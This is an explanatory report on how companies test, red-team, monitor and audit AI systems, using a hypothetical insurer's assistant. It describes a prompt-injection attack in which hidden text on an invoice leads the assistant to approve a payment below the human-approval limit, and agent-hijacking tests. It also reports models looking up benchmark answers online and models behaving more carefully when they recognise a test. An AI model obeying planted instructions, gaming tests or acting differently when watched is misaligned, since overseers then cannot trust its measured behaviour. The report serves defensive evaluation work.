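# Testing, red teaming, monitoring and audit in a company's oversight of AI

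## What is each of the four practices for?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer customers' questions, write software, screen job applicants and carry out longer tasks with little supervision. Most of them use a model, a computer program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data. Programmers did not write that behaviour line by line, so nobody can find out what the model will do by reading the program. Many models also give different answers when asked the same question twice. A company that builds or uses such a system has to learn how it behaves by checking it.

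Routine testing measures a system on prepared cases, in the same way each time and against thresholds fixed in advance, to check whether it performs as required. Red teaming is an adaptive search for ways to make the system fail or cause harm. Monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence about the system while it is in real use, so that the company knows what the system is doing now. In an audit, someone independent of the work assesses it against stated criteria and reports a conclusion, so that a board, a customer or a regulator can know whether the company's claims are reliable. A company's oversight function consists of the people, rules and records through which it carries out these practices and acts on the results.

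### The four practices at an insurer

A hypothetical insurer has an AI assistant that handles 20,000 customer conversations a day. The assistant explains what policies cover, looks up customers' records, records the details of claims and proposes small payments. The insurer buys access to the underlying model from another company and has added its own written instructions, a search tool for its policy documents, a filter that blocks certain answers, and a rule that an employee must approve any payment above $500. The filter and the approval rule are controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit a failure.

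Routine testing comes from software quality assurance, which checks programs before customers depend on them. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, an article for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, write that software developers have more than four decades of experience with such methods, and they warn AI specialists against reinventing them. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. In 1986, flaws in its software led to several deaths. Operations could run in the wrong order, a type of error that occurs unpredictably and is hard to reproduce.

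At the insurer, claims staff write 1,000 questions and agree on the right answers. Management sets a pass mark of 98 percent before anyone runs the test. The assistant gets 985 right and passes. If customers' questions resemble the prepared ones, and each conversation contains one question, an error rate of 1.5 percent still means 300 wrong answers a day. Management cannot tell from the score whether customers' questions do resemble the prepared ones.

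Red teaming began in the military, and the US military used the term as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). A red team modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team represented the United States. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) recounts that military red teams also tried to slip through their own side's front lines, before the term moved into computer security and then AI. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta describe red teaming as originally an exercise in critical thinking, and complain that AI companies have narrowed it to finding flaws in models.

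The insurer's red team poses as customers. One tester claims to be a policyholder's husband and asks for her new address. Another uploads a repair invoice with a line of tiny text that instructs the assistant to approve the payment. When an approach fails, the testers change it and try again, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. If the assistant approves the payment, the team records a finding, which sets out the weakness, the evidence for it, its severity and the name of the person who must deal with it. After fixing the weakness, the insurer keeps the invoice as a regression test, which it reruns after every change to check that the fault has not come back. If the testers find nothing, the result is harder to interpret. The assistant may be robust, or these testers may have had too little time, access or imagination.

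Monitoring comes from the operation of live systems. Engineers who run telephone networks, power stations and large websites watch gauges, logs and alarms because working equipment may later fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that develops measurement methods and voluntary guidance, applied the idea to AI. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST (2023) describes ongoing testing or monitoring as the usual way to confirm that a deployed system performs as intended.

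The insurer monitors its assistant with automatic counters, which track how often it hands a customer to an employee and how often customers complain, and with reviewers, who read 200 conversations a day, or one in a hundred. In November a storm floods part of the country. Questions about flood damage, which were rare among the 1,000 prepared questions, become a large share of the traffic. Reviewers notice that the assistant is quoting last year's terms, but only after customers have received wrong answers. Specialists call such a change drift, a shift over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results apply less well. If a customer has turned down a hotel room because the assistant wrongly told her she had no cover, the insurer also has an incident, an event in which the system caused harm or came close to it.

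The model for audit is the audit of company accounts. Managers draw up the accounts, investors cannot inspect the books themselves, and an outside accountant examines the evidence and gives an opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, sets standards for auditors, inspects their firms and disciplines them. Even the stronger of the two levels of confidence that financial auditors usually offer, "reasonable assurance", falls short of certainty, and the public often believes that an audit guarantees more than it does, such as the absence of fraud. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, draw on this history to argue for outside audits of the leading AI companies. They write that letting companies assess themselves has a poor record in other industries.

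An auditor at the insurer might check the annual report's claim that an employee approves every payment above $500. The auditor draws 60 such payments from the bank's records, because the assistant's team could have left some out of its own list, and looks for an approval for each. Three payments have none, so the auditor reports that the control did not work as the company described. That finding is useful to the board, but it doesn't show whether the assistant explains flood cover correctly, because the audit didn't cover that. Audits require different degrees of independence, and an internal auditor who had no part in building or running the assistant could do this one.

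| | Routine testing | Red teaming | Monitoring | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does it perform as required? | How can someone make it fail? | What is it doing now? | Are the company's claims reliable? |
| Object examined | The model or the system, on prepared cases | The model or the system, under attack or strain | The system in real use | Claims, controls and records, and often the system as well |
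| Usual timing | Before release and after every change | Before release and after major changes | Continuously from launch | At set intervals or after a major event |
| Who does it | The builders or a separate test team | Specialists, inside or outside, who think like attackers | Operating staff, with automatic alerts | Someone independent of the work |
| What it produces | Scores against thresholds | Findings, each with evidence, a severity and an owner | Logs, trends, alerts and incident reports | A reported conclusion |
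| What a clean result does not prove | That the system will cope with unfamiliar cases | That no weakness exists | That nothing went wrong unseen, or that tomorrow will be like today | That the system is sound in matters outside the criteria, or after it changes |

There is some direct evidence that an AI application's measured risk depends on the type of check. NIST (2025) examined chatbot applications in three ways in a pilot evaluation called ARIA 0.1. Model testing sent each application a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to break the application's guardrails, for example by getting a television guide to give away the ending of a series, a harmless stand-in for private information. In field testing, people used the applications for ordinary purposes such as planning a meal or a trip. (This comes close to real use but is not monitoring, since NIST set the tasks.) Annotators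 then judged the conversations, and NIST turned their judgements into risk scores with a maximum of 10. A travel planner scored 0.72 in model testing, 3.52 in red teaming and 3.06 in field testing, while a meal planner scored 6.30, 3.74 and 3.56.

The pilot used few cases. The fixed list had five prompts for the travel planner and eight for the meal planner. Those eight included a nut allergy, a coeliac patient and a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", so a few bad answers could have pushed the score up. The annotators' questions also differed somewhat between the three kinds of test. The pilot therefore cannot show which method is the strictest, but it does show that a score from one method can be a bad guide to the others. A company that had run only the fixed prompts would have seen almost nothing to worry about in the travel planner.

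### TEVV

US agencies group much of this activity under the term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes the purpose of TEVV as providing evidence that systems can meet goals "while minimizing negative impacts".

The four practices do not form a sequence. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard uses "evaluation" as the umbrella term for any documented, methodical attempt to determine how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation among many, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for measuring some characteristic. Verification checks that a system matches the specification its builders were working to, and validation checks that it meets the needs of its intended use.

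A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the insurer's contract calls for an assistant that replies within five seconds and hands customers to an employee on request, and the supplier verifies that it does both. The insurer then discovers that a fifth of its customers write in Spanish, which the contract never mentioned and the assistant handles badly. The assistant meets the contract, but the insurer cannot use it as planned. According to NIST, validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use, the context and the organisation's own requirements.

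The four practices correspond only loosely to TEVV. Routine testing matches NIST's "testing". Spring and Bawa also include red teaming in TEVV, although specialists disagree about whether it is a form of testing. Monitoring overlaps with the repeated evaluation that NIST recommends because results go out of date. An audit may use any TEVV method, but independence is part of what defines an audit, and the TEVV terms don't specify who does the checking. Not all writers use these terms as NIST does. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, which is closer to what the insurer's auditor did with the 60 payments than to comparing a product with its specification.

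None of this vocabulary is settled yet. In August 2026, NIST still listed its proposed TEVV standard as a draft outline and was inviting comments on the definitions of the four terms until October 6. When one of these terms appears in a contract or policy, it helps to check how that document defines it.

### Developer and deployer, model and system

The insurer and its supplier are in different positions. A developer makes a model, and a deployer uses it in a product or process. Some companies do both, including most of the well-known AI firms, which sell access to their models and also run their own chatbots. The distinction can be unclear when a company modifies an existing model. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposals concern the most capable models, count a company as a developer if it trains a model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do, for instance by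 training it further or giving it important new tools.

The developer and the insurer each know things the other does not. The developer knows how it trained the model and can test it across thousands of subjects, but it has never read the insurer's policy documents and may not know that the assistant proposes payments. The insurer knows its customers and its rules but cannot see the training data. NIST identifies this split as an obstacle to evaluation wherever long supply chains connect the makers of components with their users. The insurer therefore cannot simply adopt the developer's test results. It also cannot make up for everything the developer left undone. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a company that builds on a leading model is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model or system.

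Developers often study the model, while deployers study the system. The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The system is everything a customer deals with. At the insurer, it consists of the model, the instructions, the document search, the filter, the link to customer records and the employees who approve payments. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that red teams need people trained in ordinary computer security as well as in AI, because AI systems increasingly involve many layers of software around a model.

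Suppose the developer has shown that its model almost never reveals personal information, even when a tester presses it. The insurer connects that model to a lookup tool with an old fault that sometimes makes it return the wrong record when two customers share a name and a birth date. The assistant then reads one customer's claims history to another. The model correctly used the record it received, and a test of the model alone would not have exposed the fault. Such a test can also make the assistant look worse than it is, because the model may produce an offensive sentence that the insurer's filter would stop.

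Brundage and colleagues call drawing a conclusion about the whole from one part in isolation an "abstraction error". In an example from NIST's *Outline*, an organisation sets out to assess the security of a system but examines only the model. Its findings leave out areas such as infrastructure, so they do not describe the security of the system. Majumdar and colleagues find the same mistake in red teaming and propose two exercises, one for the model and a broader one for the whole system over its lifetime.

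### When a company says "audited"

Loose use of the word "audited" can obscure all these distinctions. For example, the developer's sales brochure might describe its model as "audited for insurance use" when the developer's own engineers have only run a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers, and the model got 94 percent of them right. That is respectable routine testing, but the insurer's purchasing manager, who knows the word from company accounts, assumes that an outsider chose what to examine, compared it with published criteria and signed the conclusion. She also assumes that the examination covered the assistant her customers will use, although the engineers ran only the model. She therefore cancels the insurer's own review of the payment approvals, and nobody notices that three in every sixty are missing.

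Bogen (2025) reports in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that people use "red teaming", "auditing", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for dramatically different activities. Her team looked at, by her estimate, probably hundreds of assessment efforts in industry, academia and government, and sorted them by how broad the search was and how independent the assessors were. She worries that loose terms let companies and lawmakers point to an exercise that looks rigorous but gives false confidence.

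Even when a company uses the word "audit" correctly, it still matters what the auditor examined. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools using a specific bias metric. Bogen considers this excellent for comparing results across organisations but poor for discovering new forms of discrimination. An employer whose tool has been through such an audit can truthfully call it independently audited, yet may still have no evidence about unfairness that the metric does not capture.

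## What can routine performance testing show before release?

The insurer's assistant answered 985 of 1,000 prepared questions correctly, and the pass mark was 980. A score like this is often the main evidence management has when deciding whether to let customers use a system. How much it shows depends on how the insurer built and ran the test, and on how closely the test resembles customers' later conversations with the assistant.

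Official advice on such tests is recent. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, names companies that deploy AI among the intended readers and invited comments until March 31. The guide still appears to be a draft, since NIST's list of recent AI announcements in early December 2026 included no final version. A second guide, *Best Practice*, builds on the draft and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* is mainly for outside evaluators and covers only automatically graded tests of models, so a company deploying a complete system has to adapt the advice.

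### From a requirement to a decision

The insurer first has to state what the assistant must do. "Helpful and accurate" is too vague to test, so management requires the assistant to explain correctly what a policy covers in at least 98 percent of conversations. Management sets a separate requirement for serious failures, such as disclosing another customer's data or telling an insured customer that she has no cover, because an average would give a disclosed medical claim no more weight than a wrong office address.

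According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends automated benchmarks for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and describes them as weaker for subjective or changing tasks. For example, a benchmark can check the assistant's answer on whether a policy covers a burst pipe, because that question has a right answer, but people have to judge whether the assistant treated a bereaved customer with tact.

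The insurer next needs to choose its test questions. Claims staff tend to write tidy questions in the language of the policy, while customers misspell words, ask two things at once and forget to mention which policy they hold. The International Network advises evaluators to match the format, style and difficulty of real use as far as they can. It also warns against reporting a score on questions that the team used to improve the system. If the insurer rewrites the assistant's instructions until it passes 1,000 particular questions, the pass shows only that the rewriting worked on those questions. As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score, with no overlap. Under that split, an insurer that wants 1,000 questions in its final test needs about 3,300 to 5,000 in total.

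Management sets the metric and the threshold before anyone sees a result, so that no one is tempted to choose ones the assistant already meets. The choice of metric can greatly change the result. Some published scores count a question as solved if any of the model's several attempts succeeds. That may suit a programmer who can run each attempt and keep the one that works, but the insurer's customers get one answer and usually cannot tell whether it is right.

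The test team then does a small run to catch technical faults before the full run, in which it asks every question several times. It keeps the complete transcripts and records the model version, supplier, settings and instructions, because these details affect the result. For example, two suppliers can run the same model in ways that give it materially different abilities.

Five runs of 1,000 questions produce 5,000 answers to mark, and companies often give the marking to a second model with written criteria. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites evidence that such graders can favour an answer because of its position, its length or its origin in the same model. Even small faults in grading matter when the assistant makes few mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly fails 1 percent of good answers and wrongly passes 20 percent of bad ones. An assistant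 that gives 985 good answers to 1,000 questions would score about 978 and fail, and nearly half of the recorded errors would be the grader's.

The International Network therefore tells evaluators to compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample. For the insurer, a random sample of 200 answers would contain about three mistakes, too few to show how many the grader misses. Claims staff should therefore also plant some wrong answers and count how many the grader catches. An automatic grader may also grade the same answer differently a second time. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools and images, had an automatic grader mark the same transcripts three times, and one model's success rate varied by 1.9 percentage points. The differences did not change which model scored highest, but the insurer's assistant passed by only half a point, so a variation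 of that size could change its result.

The score needs a margin of error, which NIST also recommends in its draft. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of what customers ask, a standard 95 percent interval for the assistant's true accuracy runs from about 97.5 to 99.1 percent, or between 180 and 490 wrong answers a day. The pass mark lies inside this interval, and an assistant with a true accuracy of exactly 98 percent would score 985 or better about 15 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the true accuracy is above 98 percent, management has to require at least 988 correct answers.

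Management can also set the consequences in advance. It might block the release below 980, allow the assistant only to draft answers for employees from 980 to 987, and let it answer customers directly at 988 or above.

The result applies only to the version that the insurer tested. The insurer needs to rerun the test after changing the model, an instruction or a policy document, and may also need to rerun it because of a supplier's change that it has not noticed. Suppose the score falls from 985 to 982 after an update. A question-by-question comparison shows that the new version corrects 10 of the old version's errors but makes 13 new ones. With 23 changed answers, chance alone can easily produce a difference of three, so there is little reason to think the new version is worse overall. The 13 new errors are still worth reading, particularly if they all concern the same policy.

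### The test's own questions and others like them

The margin of error above depends on what the insurer wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that a single score often does not distinguish. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions that the test could have included.

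The insurer's score could have come out differently for two reasons. The assistant might have answered the same questions differently on another day, and the staff might have written other questions. Only the first of these affects benchmark accuracy. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is approximately:

- for benchmark accuracy, *W* / (*nK*)
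- for generalized accuracy, *B* / *n* + *W* / (*nK*)

Here *W* is the typical variance between repeated results on one question, and *B* is the variance between questions in how often the assistant answers correctly. More runs shrink only the terms that contain *W*.

If the assistant gets the same 15 questions wrong every time, *W* is zero and the insurer knows the assistant's benchmark accuracy exactly. The margin on generalized accuracy stays at plus or minus about three quarters of a percentage point however often the insurer repeats the test, and only new questions will reduce it. If the assistant has a 98.5 percent chance of answering correctly on every question, *B* is zero and five runs cut the margin to about a third of a point. The insurer can look at its repeated runs to see which case is closer to its own before it pays for a bigger test.

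Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 leading language models and three public benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They compared simple averages with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty as well as each AI model's ability. Both approaches gave similar accuracy figures. The mixed model gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy, but it required more assumptions about the data.

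NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A supplier may then be right that its model beat a rival's on a benchmark, but a buyer would still have no good evidence that the model does better on other questions of that kind. The study also found only a weak relationship between the estimated difficulty of the GPQA-Diamond questions and their writers' difficulty labels, so claims staff should be wary of leaving out questions because they look easy.

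Generalized accuracy still applies only to questions like those in the test. If claims staff wrote none of the test questions in Spanish, no statistical method can estimate the assistant's accuracy in Spanish from the results.

### What an average hides

Two assistants can have the same average accuracy but fail in different ways. Suppose each gets 90 percent of 1,000 questions right. The first always fails on the same 100 questions, most of them about subletting. The second has a 90 percent chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked. The insurer can work around the first assistant's weakness by sending subletting questions to an employee. It can't do this for the second, which may get any question wrong and may give contradictory answers to a customer who asks the same thing twice.

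Repeated runs distinguish the two. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of AI agents that use websites, counts the tasks an agent completes in at least one of three runs and the tasks it completes in all three. For the insurer's first assistant, both figures would be 90 percent. For the second, they would be 99.9 percent and 73 percent.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument to NIST. NIST's draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task themselves. They add that 90 percent accuracy may be good enough for a system that assists a person but inadequate for one that acts alone. The insurer's product does both, because an employee approves large payments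 but nobody checks an explanation of cover before the customer reads it.

The comment draws on research by the same group. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The insurer's first assistant would score 1 and the second 0.64. An assistant that was wrong every time would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

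Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and a model's ability to predict its own failures. The comment, based on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, describes the findings as preliminary. Newer models may be more reliable, but a buyer cannot infer this from a higher accuracy score.

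Setting a model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters into its choice of words, to zero does not remove all variation between runs, because the way computers group and process requests also affects the output. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested programs that judge whether add-ons for AI agents are malicious, running each three times on the same material. Overall scores hardly changed in most settings, yet two of the programs changed their verdicts on 57.4 and 64.3 percent of the items in one collection. Errors in one direction had largely offset errors in the other.

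Open-ended work can be even less stable. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer feedback records and asked for the main themes, such as the top customer complaints. They measured how much the list changed between runs, on a scale from 0 (the same themes) to 1 (no themes in common). The model alone scored 0.765, which would mean only about one matching theme between two lists of five. Their own company's system, which first sorts records into fixed categories, scored 0.104. They matched themes automatically by name, so some of the measured change may only be different wording, although the ranking held when they made the matching stricter or looser. They also stress that they measured stability, not correctness, since a system can repeat the same wrong answer. If the insurer wanted its assistant to summarise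 complaints for the board, one good summary would be poor evidence that next month's will be comparable.

### When the test finds no serious failure

All 15 of the assistant's wrong answers were minor. None of the 1,000 test conversations contained a serious failure as the insurer defined it, but the true rate of such failures may still be above zero.

Let *p* be the probability of a serious failure in one conversation. If conversations are independent, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

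(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.3 percent. At 20,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean 60 serious failures daily.

The true number of failures may be zero, so the insurer should not expect 60 a day. But if the failure rate were exactly 0.3 percent, one test in twenty would still show no failures, and management has to decide whether it can accept that much doubt.

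| Test conversations, all without a serious failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows, in 20,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

The insurer would have to run and correctly mark 60,000 test conversations, equal to three days of its traffic, to bring the bound down to one serious failure a day. A single serious failure among 1,000 conversations would raise the bound to about 0.47 percent, or 95 a day. For rare and costly failures, adding a control, such as an employee's approval, will often be cheaper than testing until the bound is low enough.

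The bound of 60 applies only while customers ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as in the test conversations. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 test conversations concerned floods, and the assistant handled all ten well. The upper bound on the serious failure rate for flood conversations is then 26 percent. (The 3/*n* shortcut is slightly too high for so few cases.) If there were 4,000 flood conversations a day after a storm, the test results would be compatible with about 1,000 serious failures a day.

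Dependent cases do as much damage and are harder to notice. A test team may produce 1,000 conversations by writing 50 situations and having a model reword each one 20 times. If the assistant handles every rewording of a situation the same way, the insurer has tested only 50 independent cases, and the bound rises to 5.8 percent, or more than 1,100 failures a day. The dependence is usually partial. A rough correction divides the number of conversations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 conversations are equivalent to about 208 independent ones, and the bound is 1.4 percent, or roughly 290 failures a day. Repeated runs of one question are also dependent, so asking 200 questions five times each is a good way to study consistency but does not provide 1,000 independent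 cases.

Faulty scoring also weakens the bound. If the grader misses 30 percent of serious failures at random, 1,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as 700 accurately graded ones, and the bound rises to 0.43 percent, or 86 failures a day. But graders rarely miss failures at random. A grader that uses last year's policy terms will pass every answer that quotes them, so the test provides no bound on that kind of failure.

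### How well test results predict behaviour in use

Even a correctly calculated score can mislead if the model has seen the questions before. Developers train models on vast amounts of text, some of which contains public benchmarks and their answers. A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used a solution it had found online and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. The analysis, which covered models released in 2024 and 2025, found no such cases for the other models on that benchmark. Reviewers could not have identified these few cases from the scores alone.

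One defence is to keep the questions secret. In summer 2026 NIST began a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST warned against reading too much into the early results because the programme started with few datasets and tasks. The insurer's questions start out private, but it sends them to its supplier whenever it runs the test. Its contract should forbid the supplier from training on them, and the test team should regularly replace some of the questions.

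No list of test cases covers everything customers will do. They change the subject halfway through, upload a blurred photograph or ask about two policies that contradict each other. The Princeton University researchers report that agents often cope well with technical faults, such as a tool that fails to respond, but have trouble when someone phrases the same request differently. A test team can check for this by rewording questions, as long as it does not count the rewordings as independent cases. Field tests like those in NIST's ARIA pilot can help with situations nobody has thought of, because they may reveal effects "not known ahead of time", according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. People who try to make the assistant fail are a different problem because they adapt to its answers.

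A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested and behave differently as a result, which specialists call evaluation awareness. For example, the insurer's test conversations might all come from a customer named Jane Test, contain no spelling mistakes and end after one question. If the model behaves more carefully in response to such cues, its score will overstate how careful it is with real customers. The International Network lists this as a common problem in evaluation and asks evaluators to report any case where a model's output mentions that it may be under test. A lack of such mentions is weak evidence that the model was unaware, because a model can recognise a test without saying so, and researchers have no settled way to measure unspoken awareness.

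Evaluation awareness probably matters less in a test question about burst pipes than in a test of whether the assistant will break a rule when it seems able to do so unnoticed. The insurer can check for an effect by presenting the same situation twice, once in an obviously artificial form and once copied from a real conversation. If the assistant follows the rule only in the artificial version, management should not rely on the artificial tests. If it behaves the same way in both, signs of a test may not affect its behaviour, or it may have recognised both as tests.

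### Bringing the test closer to real use

Drawing test cases from real use reduces the problems of leaked questions, missing situations and artificial cues. The insurer has recordings of customers' calls to its employees. It can draw a random sample, remove the personal details, have claims staff agree on the right answers and use these conversations as its test. The mix of topics and languages will then match that of last year's customers, as will the spelling if the sample includes written messages. But people may talk to a machine differently than to an employee, and last year's calls contain nothing about a policy that goes on sale next month.

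A trial run tests the assistant on customer messages as they arrive. Employees keep answering customers while the assistant receives a copy of each message and drafts a reply that nobody sends. Reviewers compare the drafts with what the employees wrote. Because the messages are real and current, they contain few of the cues that mark an artificial test. The insurer must ensure the assistant cannot change records or propose payments during the trial, or the trial will have real effects.

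The number of drafts reviewers can check limits what a trial run can show. In two weeks the assistant could draft replies in 280,000 conversations, but reviewers who read 200 a day would check only 2,800. If they chose those at random and found no serious failures, the upper bound on the serious failure rate would be about 0.11 percent, or 21 failures a day. The trial also cannot show whether a customer would have misunderstood the assistant's draft, objected to it or asked a follow-up question, because the customer responds to the employee instead.

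Only release can show that, and the insurer can limit the harm by releasing the assistant to a few customers first. Suppose the insurer sends a random 1 percent of conversations, or 200 a day, to the assistant. If the true rate of serious failures is 0.3 percent, the insurer has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one within five days, by the same arithmetic as before. It would expect about three in that time, compared with 300 if it had released the assistant to everyone. The selection has to be random because volunteers and employees' relatives are likely to be more patient, and more comfortable with computers, than the average customer.

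Before the first stage begins, management should write down which results will let the release grow and which will stop it. It also needs a way to return customers to employees within minutes. At 1 percent, the reviewers, who can read 200 conversations a day, can cover every one. At 5 percent they can read only one in five, so they are more likely to miss serious failures that customers do not report, and more people are exposed to those failures.

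## What does red teaming find that routine testing misses?

A red team can find failures that nobody thought to put in a routine test, because it chooses each attempt in light of the last reply. Suppose the assistant gives away a customer's address only when a request combines one particular claimed identity, one particular reason and one particular format, with ten plausible choices for each. Claims staff are unlikely to have put that combination in their own test, since honest customers have no reason to use it. Testers who try the 1,000 possible combinations in random order need about 500 attempts on average to find it. But if each right choice visibly changes the reply, for example from a refusal to a follow-up question, a tester who notices can settle the identity, then the reason, then the format, in at most 30 attempts. If the replies contain no such clues, adapting gives no advantage.

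NIST tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, for agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while doing a task. The upgraded model resisted previously tested attacks far better than its predecessor had. But when NIST staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute devised new attacks for it, those attacks succeeded much more often than the old ones. A company that had rerun only the old attacks would have thought the upgrade much safer than it was.

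### From scenario to retest

A red-team exercise starts with a harm and works back to the ways someone could cause it. Microsoft's red team recommends this order in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), and describes each case by the system, the actor, the weakness and the impact. For the insurer's invoice with the line of tiny text, the actor is a dishonest policyholder, the weakness is that the assistant treats text in a document as an instruction, and the impact is a payment for repairs that nobody made. The actor can also be an ordinary user who means no harm. After a house fire, a distressed customer might mistake a curt answer for a refusal and never file a claim.

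The plan next sets the scope and rules. The insurer's testers work on a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a bank connection that moves no money. The plan names the version, the permitted tools, the days available and the person to call if real customer data turns up. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists questions for planners, including two that are easy to skip, how much risk is acceptable and how to judge whether the exercise succeeded. Management should also write down which findings would delay the launch, because deciding gets harder as the date approaches. Majumdar and colleagues warn that contact with harmful material can hurt the testers themselves, so the plan needs to include breaks and support if the scenarios involve abuse or self-harm.

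The choice of testers strongly affects what red teaming finds. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six exercises from 2023 or earlier. Testers recruited from the public typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to focus on whichever harm was easiest to produce, while subject specialists explored risks in more detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can also change the results. The insurer might assemble a team of a security specialist, a fraud investigator, a claims handler and a native Spanish speaker, and record who they were alongside what they found.

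The testers log every attempt, including those that fail, with the version, the files, the replies and any action the assistant took. They need the failures to calculate how often an attack works. In this exercise, a tester uploads the invoice with the hidden line, and the assistant proposes a payment of $480. One success may be a fluke or a misreading, so a colleague repeats the attempt exactly, and the assistant proposes the payment in 2 of 50 tries.

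The team has to follow a failure to its end to judge how severe it is. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-teaming exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, which leaves open whether anyone could use it. Here, the $480 proposal is below the $500 approval limit, so it passes without human review and the test bank records a transfer. The same weakness would be less serious with a $5,000 invoice if the approval rule worked.

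The red team reports the finding and the product team fixes it, which is also how Microsoft divides the work. The product team could instruct the assistant to ignore commands in uploaded documents, but this fix relies on the model that has just failed. Requiring an employee to check every payment based on an uploaded invoice costs more but does not depend on the model's behaviour.

Suppose the product team chooses the new instruction, and the testers run the invoice another 50 times without the attack succeeding. If the failure rate were still 4 percent, they would have a 13 percent chance of seeing this result anyway. They need 74 clean runs in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent. They should also attack the repair with new wording and new kinds of document, because a fix often stops only the version of the attack that the product team saw. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect several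 such cycles of breaking and fixing. Majumdar and colleagues add a check that the fix causes no new problems. For example, the assistant might now reject honest invoices, which would make it worse for most customers. Rerunning the 1,000 routine questions may not reveal this unless some of them include an invoice.

### Failures outside the model

Microsoft's experience suggests that red teaming often covers more than a model. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, the company's team carried out 80 operations covering 100 products from 2021 onwards. Apps and features made up 45 percent of the products, plugins 16 percent, "copilots" (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15 percent, and models 24 percent.

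In one case that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, an application that used AI to process videos relied on an outdated piece of ordinary software. An attacker could have reached the company's internal systems by uploading a specially made video file. They also found that attackers do not have to compute gradients, which requires access to a model's internal workings. Any policyholder with a computer could therefore attack the insurer's system, but the insurer's own red team can also do useful work without access to the internal workings of the supplier's model.

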